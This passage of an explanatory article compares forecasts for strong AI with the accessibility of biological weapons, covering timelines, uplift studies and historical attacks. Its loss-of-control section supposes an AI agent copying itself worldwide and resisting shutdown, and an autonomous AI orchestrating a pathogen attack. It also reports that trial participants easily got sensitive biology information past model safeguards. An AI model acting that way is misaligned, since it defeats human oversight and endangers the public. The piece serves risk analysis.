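# Strong AI and accessible biological weapons: timing, predictability, and whether to address the two risks together

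## What exactly is being compared?

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. An accessible biological weapon is one that could cause mass deaths and that one person or a small group could make without a state programme. Since about 2000, people who rank global dangers have put both near the top. They have asked which will arrive first, which is harder to foresee, and whether safe AI could protect against biological weapons. Their answers differ widely, partly because they disagree about the technology and partly because they compare unlike things, such as a date with a yearly probability.

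A single program that could do the work of a tax lawyer, a structural engineer and a research chemist would count as strong AI, but one that only plays chess would not. A disease that kills millions would be an accessible weapon if three people with biology degrees could produce it in a rented laboratory, but not if making it took a government institute and thousands of staff. Many forecasts concern engineered pathogens, which are disease-causing organisms that somebody has deliberately altered or built in a laboratory. This category only partly overlaps with accessible weapons, because a state can engineer a pathogen and a small group can release a natural one.

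### Where the comparison came from

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the two dangers into one argument in his magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He held that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building devices from single molecules) differ from the weapons of the twentieth century. Those weapons required rare materials, protected information or large facilities, whereas knowledge alone might be enough for the new technologies. Their products can also copy themselves, so one release may grow beyond control. Joy feared that intelligent machines would displace the human species. He had a narrower worry about genetic engineering, which was that somebody would create a plague, whether for military use, by accident or as terrorism.

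Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, covered a longer list of dangers in his book *Our Final Century*, from super-eruptions and asteroids to engineered viruses and a takeover by super-intelligent machines. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) focused on how many people might gain destructive power. If millions of people could each set off a doomsday machine, one person's error could kill everyone. He thought this extreme was perhaps too unstable ever to arise, but expected that, long before then, lone fanatics would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks. His best-known estimate gives present civilisation, rather than the human species, no better than even odds of surviving the century, counting all causes together. Reviewing the book in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, Tickell quoted these odds and expressed more faith in human ingenuity.

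Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, ranked the two risks directly in an email interview. Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu, emailed researchers questions about AI risk and published the replies, most of them on the community forum LessWrong. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists the questions and the people who answered. When Kruel asked whether the risks from AI outweigh other existential risks, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and put an engineered biological pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about the pathogen.

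Kruel had also asked respondents to suppose that nobody did anything to reduce the risks. Legg's reply is therefore good evidence of how one AI researcher ranked his worries, but weak evidence about pathogens. He was unsure about AI as well. When asked how likely human extinction was within about a year of human-level AI, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord later published probabilities for both dangers.

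### Catastrophe, misuse and loss of control

A global catastrophe is an event that causes deaths or damage on a world scale, but forecasters set different thresholds. Some use 100,000 deaths, and others use 1% of humanity, now about 80 million people. A pandemic that killed one person in fifty and then died out would meet either threshold. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. This includes outcomes with survivors, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

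The choice of threshold affects how much forecasters disagree, as well as the probabilities they give. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in biological risk and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts) estimated the probabilities of catastrophe and of extinction by 2100. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that, for engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' medians were 0.8% for catastrophe and 0.01% for extinction, while the specialists' were 3% and 1%. The specialists' median was therefore about four times as high for catastrophe and 100 times as high for extinction. The claim that "experts and forecasters disagree about biological risk" is unclear unless it specifies the threshold.

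Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with a technology, as when a fanatic uses a chatbot to help spread a disease. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and cannot stop it from pursuing. For example, an AI agent told to keep a service running might copy itself to computers around the world and defeat every attempt to switch it off.

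The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes the fanatic's act as malicious use and the runaway agent as a malfunction. It reserves "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a case requires a system that is able to undermine human control, is inclined to do so, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judges that AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities. It also records sharp disagreement among experts over whether extinction by this route is plausible.

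The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has put both routes into one formula. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, invites experts to assign probabilities to four statements:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI (one that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks) at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, somebody will intentionally instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
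- C: given A, somebody will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of self-preservation.
- D: even then, existing defences will prevent the catastrophe.

The overall risk is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent once A is true. Suppose, for illustration, that A and D each have a probability of 50% and that B and C each have a probability of 20%. The bracketed term is then 36% and the overall risk is 9%. If governments eliminated misuse, P(B) would fall to zero, but the overall risk would still be 5%. Bengio counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic, as well as mass death. He also argues that an AI system could become a major threat before it surpassed people at everything,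 if it were good enough at, say, manipulation. Danger from AI could therefore begin before strong AI arrives.

### Two senses of "maturing"

A threat can mature on a particular date, when somebody crosses a capability threshold by building a machine that does something no earlier machine could, as happened with the first powered flight. It can also mature gradually, as the annual risk (the probability that the harm happens in a given year) rises. The risk of flooding, for example, rises gradually as a city spreads across its flood plain.

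Forecasters usually date strong AI as a single event. Kruel asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050, but nobody asked him for the corresponding years for a pathogen. Joy similarly thought an intelligent robot possible by 2030 but described genetic engineering as already far along, without giving a date.

Biological forecasts more often take the form of a rate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives one from cumulative probabilities. The median domain expert gave a 1.22% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030, and an 8% chance by 2050. The increase between those dates averages roughly 0.35% a year, about double the 0.18% a year before 2030. For superforecasters, the implied rate rises from 0.04% to 0.06%. After 2050,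 both groups' forecasts imply a lower rate of 0.05% a year, so "rising risk" describes only the next few decades. The paper treats these shifts as weak evidence because most are much smaller than the spread of the forecasters' beliefs.

Suppose someone expects strong AI in twenty years and wants to know which threat comes first. At a constant annual risk r, the probability of at least one such pandemic before strong AI arrives is 1 − (1 − r)^20. This is 6.8% at the experts' annual rate of 0.35% and 1.2% at the superforecasters' 0.06%, and both are substantial chances of an event that would kill more than 80 million people. The wait for an even chance of the event is about 0.69/r years, which is roughly 200 years at the experts' rate and more than 1,100 at the superforecasters', but these long waits don't make the pathogen a problem only for distant descendants.

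The comparison is also flawed because the AI date refers to a capability, while the biological rate refers to a harm. A fair comparison would use two capabilities (when a machine could do nearly all intellectual work and when a small group could make a mass-casualty weapon) or two harms, year by year. Many AI dates also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. Kruel told his respondents to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, so their estimates exclude futures in which a pandemic halts it first.

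Rees instead predicted an event with a deadline. He bet on the website Long Bets that a single episode of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017 for $400. Such a bet tests whether the harm has occurred, but it cannot show whether the means existed, because people who could make such a weapon may choose not to. It also counts laboratory accidents, which are neither misuse nor loss of control.

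Even this simple criterion proved hard to apply. Covid-19 far exceeded the threshold, but the terms excluded natural pandemics. Rees and Pinker explained in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021) that they had put off settling the bet because they could not rule out a laboratory leak. Ridley (2024) reported that they would settle at the end of December 2024, and expected Rees to pay.

Some researchers estimate how much the yearly biological risk would change if AI crossed a capability threshold. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert in the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, put the baseline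 at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This approach treats the AI milestone as an event with a date and the biological risk as a yearly rate that jumps when developers reach the milestone.

### How the two risks bear on each other

In the simplest case, the two dangers are independent. A sect with its own trained biologists could start an epidemic without using AI, and an AI system that escaped control could cause damage through power grids and banks, with no pathogen involved. If the dangers were always independent, a forecaster could estimate each risk separately and then combine the estimates, and which danger arrived first would affect little except which one to prepare for first.

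AI can also cause biological danger, usually through misuse. The usual measure is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when they use AI. If 10 in 100 novices finish a laboratory exercise unaided and 15 in 100 finish it with an AI assistant, the uplift is five percentage points. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* contains a six-parameter model of the consequences. It covers the number of people with the intent and resources to attack, their rates of technical and operational success, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number who would die. An AI assistant would presumably affect the success rates first.

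Pinker had bet against Rees on similar reasoning. He argued that few people are eager for senseless destruction and that only a fraction of those have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. AI assistance could enlarge that fraction even if the number of would-be killers stayed the same. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or enables novices to build a weapon.

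In the less familiar route, an AI acting on its own might choose to use a pathogen and pay or persuade people to do the physical work. Such an event would be both a loss of control and a biological catastrophe. A survey with separate questions about "AI risk" and "biological risk" may count it twice, or miss it if each group of specialists leaves it to the other. Unless the questions assign such cases to one heading, nobody can safely add or rank the two answers.

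AI may also help protect against biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes its use in pathogen detection and in vaccine and drug development as a likely key part of the response to biological risk. Bengio agrees that AI could help with detection, but adds that defence against misused or rogue AI probably requires safe AI first, and that he would not rely on this defence alone. Joy rejected technological shields altogether, which he thought would come too late and might be as dangerous as the threats. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, and cited the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons as a precedent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk considered the more hopeful possibility that strong AI could help against other dangers.

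Whether AI helps attackers or defenders matters for policy. The more it helps attackers, the more its early arrival worsens the biological danger, but delaying it would also lead to more deaths to the extent that it helps defenders. The same system may help both, perhaps to different degrees or at different times.

Joy, Rees and Legg left three questions open. The first is when each threat is likely to become serious, and whether both could do so in the same few years. The second is whether strong AI is harder to predict than an accessible biological weapon, and how far past forecasts support that view. The third is whether governments, companies and funders should address the two risks together, and how much of the biological danger they could expect safe AI to remove.

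## When do forecasters expect strong AI?

Current forecasts of strong AI run from 2027 to about 2050. Forecasters mainly extend a measured trend, survey specialists, or combine many people's forecasts on a public platform. Much of the gap between the dates comes from different definitions and from conditions attached to the question. The rest comes from disagreement about how far AI will speed up its own development.

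### Extending a measured trend

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

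P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the probability is one half. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours, since it usually finishes much faster than a person. Nor does it mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the OpenAI model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

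METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January with a larger set of tasks. It estimated about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, whose confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes. By these estimates, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

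The choice among these rates shifts the forecast by more than two years. A horizon of H that doubles every d days grows to H × 2^(t/d) after t days. Starting from 320 minutes in December 2025, a horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours) is roughly 8.6 doublings away. Models would reach it in early 2028 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or in the middle of 2030 if it doubles every 196 days.

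In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and the strongest models were failing few of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

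The growth rate seems more robust than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time too.

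Multiplying task length by a given factor also raises difficulty by different amounts at different lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A bigger problem for predicting when strong AI will arrive is that METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons for mathematics are similar, but those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. Strong AI has to manage nearly all intellectual work, so its arrival depends more on the slowest fields than on the fastest.

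METR has since tried to widen its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Results were weaker where the work called for judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

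In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the charts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that the models complete far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trend suggests. He writes that the length of tasks the models could complete with 80% reliability in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Naam's evidence counts against reading a date for strong AI off METR's chart, but four months at one company is a short record for drawing a different trend.

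### From a task length to a date

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long the horizon must be. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes its choices. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an AI company would have an "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because newly tested models had continued the fast trend. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon such a system would need from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

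By August the group had doubts about the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. It extrapolates the speed-up minus one, so if programmers now work 1.5 times as fast, one doubling takes them to 2 times and another to 3 times. The new method moved their forecast dates only slightly earlier.

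METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

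Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028.

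Their separate calculations gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the calculations use METR's assessment or Anthropic's own figures. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought that the published version "is missing too much".

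Some sympathetic readers also did not fully accept the group's conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the updates point in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. The change since August shows how much one document can move such a forecast.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

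Surveys don't require choosing a trend, but their results depend on the question and on who answers. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) approached about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming no major disruption to science. The median year by which respondents saw an even chance of this was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000. Neither figure includes the seven people who answered "never".

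The forecasts also varied with who was invited. People who had attended conferences on general AI gave a median of 2040, and 65% of them replied. The most-cited AI researchers gave a median of 2050, and only 29% replied.

The latest arrival dates among current forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Assuming strong AI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). Without the assumption that strong AI arrives before 2100, their date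 for even odds is later than 2050.

Metaculus is a forecasting platform where anyone can enter and revise a forecast, and the site combines the entries. In late July 2026, its combined forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Participants decide for themselves whether to take part, so they may include more AI enthusiasts than a sample of specialists would.

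### How much of the spread is disagreement?

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | AI that a company would keep over all its software engineers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | – |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
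| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | – |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, June 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | Arrival before 2100 |

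The clearest evidence that forecasts depend on the definition of AI comes from Metaculus. In the same month, similar groups of forecasters there gave dates four years apart for two versions of general AI. The automated coder and the superhuman researcher do not count as strong AI, because a machine could replace every researcher at Anthropic and still be bad at other work, such as tax law.

Counting the chance that strong AI does not arrive this century makes the Forecasting Research Institute's date later. The AI Futures Project's dates would also be later if companies or governments deliberately slowed development, which is plausible. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while President Trump opposed it.

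Differences in definitions and conditions don't fully explain the gap between forecasts. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is, if anything, harder to achieve than AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional, yet the AI Futures Project gives it a substantial chance before 2028. The institute surveyed its experts in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and some may have changed their forecasts since. But forecasters probably disagree mainly about whether AI that speeds up AI research will keep speeding it up. If it does, models could improve within months in the fields where they are now weak. If judgement, slow experiments or messy real-world work hold it back, forecasts based on software benchmarks put strong AI too early.

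### Legg's forecast since 2011

Shane Legg has kept to one date for longer than almost anybody. In December 2011 he forecast human-level AI using a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. The mean is later than the mode because a log-normal distribution has a long tail on the late side. Counting from the end of 2011, those two figures imply a median of about 2027, with a 10% chance by 2021 and a 90% chance by 2036. However, he gave Kruel a 90% date of 2050, so he probably did not intend the distribution to represent his beliefs exactly.

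In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel's podcast interview with him that appears to date from 2023, Legg again gave a 50% chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2028 and said he would not be surprised if it did not happen by then. By AGI he meant a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He would accept that one existed once it had passed a broad set of tests and people who tried hard could no longer find a task on which it fell short. This is a lower bar than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

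Legg formed the view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would give people an incentive to find algorithms that could use them. He reasoned that in the 2020s developers would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He still held his estimate when interviewed, but the interview is too old to show what he thinks in late 2026.

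A forecaster who keeps the same date as the years pass is also updating their forecast. If someone held the 2011 distribution and judged at the end of 2026 that strong AI had not yet arrived, they would rule out about half of its probability, and their median date would move to about 2031. To keep saying 2028, they would need to have seen faster progress than the original forecast assumed.

### What a date leaves open

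A forecaster could correctly predict when strong AI will arrive and still know little about how dangerous it will be. Müller and Bostrom asked the same respondents how high-level machine intelligence would turn out for humanity in the long run. On average, respondents gave a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome and 18% to an existential catastrophe. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on course to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the aims its developers intend. That claim is about safety methods, so it would need its own evidence even if the 2027 forecast proved correct.

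We could know when strong AI will arrive and still not know who will have it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's acceleration comes from internal models that the company has not released. A fanatic with a laboratory can't use such a model unless Anthropic sells access to it or somebody steals it. Lifland and colleagues consider theft a serious possibility and think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself.

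The delay between strong AI and any serious harm is just as uncertain. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance within thirty years. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine calls the fear of a government overthrow by next May an outlier view, and reports that most people who fear such outcomes expect them in a few years rather than a few months. For a biological attack, the delay would also depend on how much of the work still needs trained people, equipment and materials.

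## How accessible are biological weapons now, and what still limits them?

As far as the public record shows, no small group has made a biological weapon that could cause mass deaths. The Soviet Union very probably did, with thousands of staff. Much of the work has become cheaper since 2000, and people can now get answers from AI models to questions that once required an experienced colleague. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, most people without training failed at the work whether or not they had AI. The trial used models from mid-2025 and excluded trained scientists, who might gain more from AI.

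### From intent to mass harm

Someone who wants to cause mass deaths with a disease has to succeed at four stages. They need to know what to make and how to make it. They need materials, which include equipment and supplies as well as an organism to start from. They have to produce enough of the agent, at sufficient quality, without infecting themselves or attracting the police. Then they have to deliver it, so that it either reaches many people directly or spreads from a few. A rough model multiplies the chances:

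P(mass harm) = P(knowledge) × P(materials) × P(production) × P(delivery),

where each probability assumes success at the stages before it.

If, for illustration, a group has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of four stages, its overall chance is about 6%. An AI system that guaranteed success at the knowledge stage would only double this, to 12.5%. If the group had no means of delivery, its overall chance would be zero however good its laboratory was. But because small improvements multiply, help that raised the chance at each stage from 50% to 60% would also roughly double the overall chance, without removing any single obstacle.

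The model starts with somebody who wants to attack, and few people do. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, according to Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* With so few cases, she says, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

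Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, agrees that lack of intent is an important barrier. But he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that intent is low, not absent. He cited Jeff Alstott, formerly of the research institute RAND, who told a US Senate committee that classified records contain evidence of a desire to use biological weapons strategically. Outsiders cannot check this evidence, so public estimates of intent are based mostly on the few known attempts.

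### The Soviet programme, Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Soviet Union had the resources for the first three stages. Its Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), most of them assumed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. A state can therefore use the labour of people who don't share its intent, which is much harder for a group of five. Moulange thinks the programme very likely produced working weapons in very large quantities, including viruses that spread between people. Soviet leaders intended them for a large war with the United States. Because that war never happened, nobody knows how well delivery would have worked.

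Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money and scientifically trained members, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Al-Qaeda made its own attempts in the early 2000s. Moulange says both groups mostly avoided diseases that spread between people, which suggests to him that they lacked resources or expertise. He also recalls basic mistakes, such as using a pathogen's vaccine strain instead of a dangerous one. He thinks today's AI could help people avoid some of the errors on the public record.

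The cult's best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used the chemical weapon sarin. It killed 14 people and severely injured 50 others. According to Transformer, the cult had planned a more effective way of spreading the sarin, which could have killed hundreds or even thousands. The attack is poor evidence about how hard it is to grow a pathogen, but it shows that a group can produce a weapon and still fall far short in spreading it.

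In 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States, killing five people in the country's deadliest biological attack of modern times. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, one person completed all four stages, but he had years of training and access to a government laboratory. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so it could kill only people whom the spores reached.

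These cases suggest that money and a few scientists were not enough to cause mass harm, while a large state programme probably was. They don't show how large a team would need to be today, because they all predate cheap DNA synthesis and capable AI.

### What has become cheaper

Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. Companies now also synthesize DNA to order and ship it by mail. In 2017 researchers used about $100,000 worth of such DNA to build an entire animal virus, one harmless to people. Suppliers can check what customers order, and the United States has recently imposed new rules on these orders, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

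Customers can also pay contract laboratories to carry out experiments, or send instructions over the internet to "cloud labs", where robots do part of the work. Transformer reports that cloud labs are starting to reduce the need for hands-on skill, but that many bioengineering tasks still have too many steps to automate fully.

Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on molecules rather than language, have made design faster and cheaper. Before 2020, working out the shape of a single protein could take months or years and hundreds of thousands of dollars. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of more than 200 million. The virus researcher Jason Kaelber writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) that about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a target worked in 2022, compared with half in 2025, so teams now need to test far fewer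 designs for each success.

Kaelber expects that smaller and smaller teams and budgets will be enough to produce a virus with new properties. But he stresses that nobody can manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biological supply chain. Cheaper design therefore helps more with knowing how to make a virus than with getting the materials and producing it.

The design tools also require some expertise. Transformer's writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and struggled to interpret the results. Moulange expects this difficulty to fade over the next few years, as general AI agents become able to run the specialised tools and explain the output in plain language.

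### Is practical skill a lasting barrier?

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey. In a biology laboratory, it includes keeping living cells free of contamination, recognizing an unhealthy culture and working out why an experiment failed.

People who think the barrier will last point to the physical work that remains. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* that AI cannot get around steps that "require physical checking". Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, considers AI more useful to organisations that already have laboratories and specialists. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, citing The Guardian, reports her view that AI amplifies these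 organisations' expertise but doesn't remove the need for it.

Scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, dispute how much protection inexperience gives. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, so a security strategy that depends on people lacking them is weak. If this is right, the barrier was lower than many people assumed even before AI.

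Moulange argues that AI is now eroding the barrier, and his main evidence is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Each question describes or pictures a failed laboratory experiment, and the respondent has to work out what went wrong. A question may have ten possible answers, several of them correct, and a respondent scores only by identifying all the correct ones. Virologists averaged only about 22% on questions in their stated areas of expertise. Teams of experts scored about 40%, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 45% in early 2025.

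*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) evaluated 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Over that period, the top score on the text-only questions of one biology test rose more than fourfold. High scores have since become common. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tie for third among 13 models with 52%, compared with 21.1% for human experts. On a related test about human pathogens, all 13 models beat the experts' 31%.

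These scores are evidence against the idea that only people with laboratory experience can troubleshoot. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher who worked on the test, told Transformer that people may call such knowledge "tacit" because they can't hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. A language model can draw on those facts without that experience. But as Moulange acknowledges, the test doesn't measure physical skills, such as how to hold a pipette. It also gives the model expert questions directly, whereas a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately and recognise a bad answer.

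*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. The 57 participants attempted eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information.

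### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, tested whether such gains carry over to a physical laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

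The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The other two tested basic measuring skills and a form of analysis. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could retry as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

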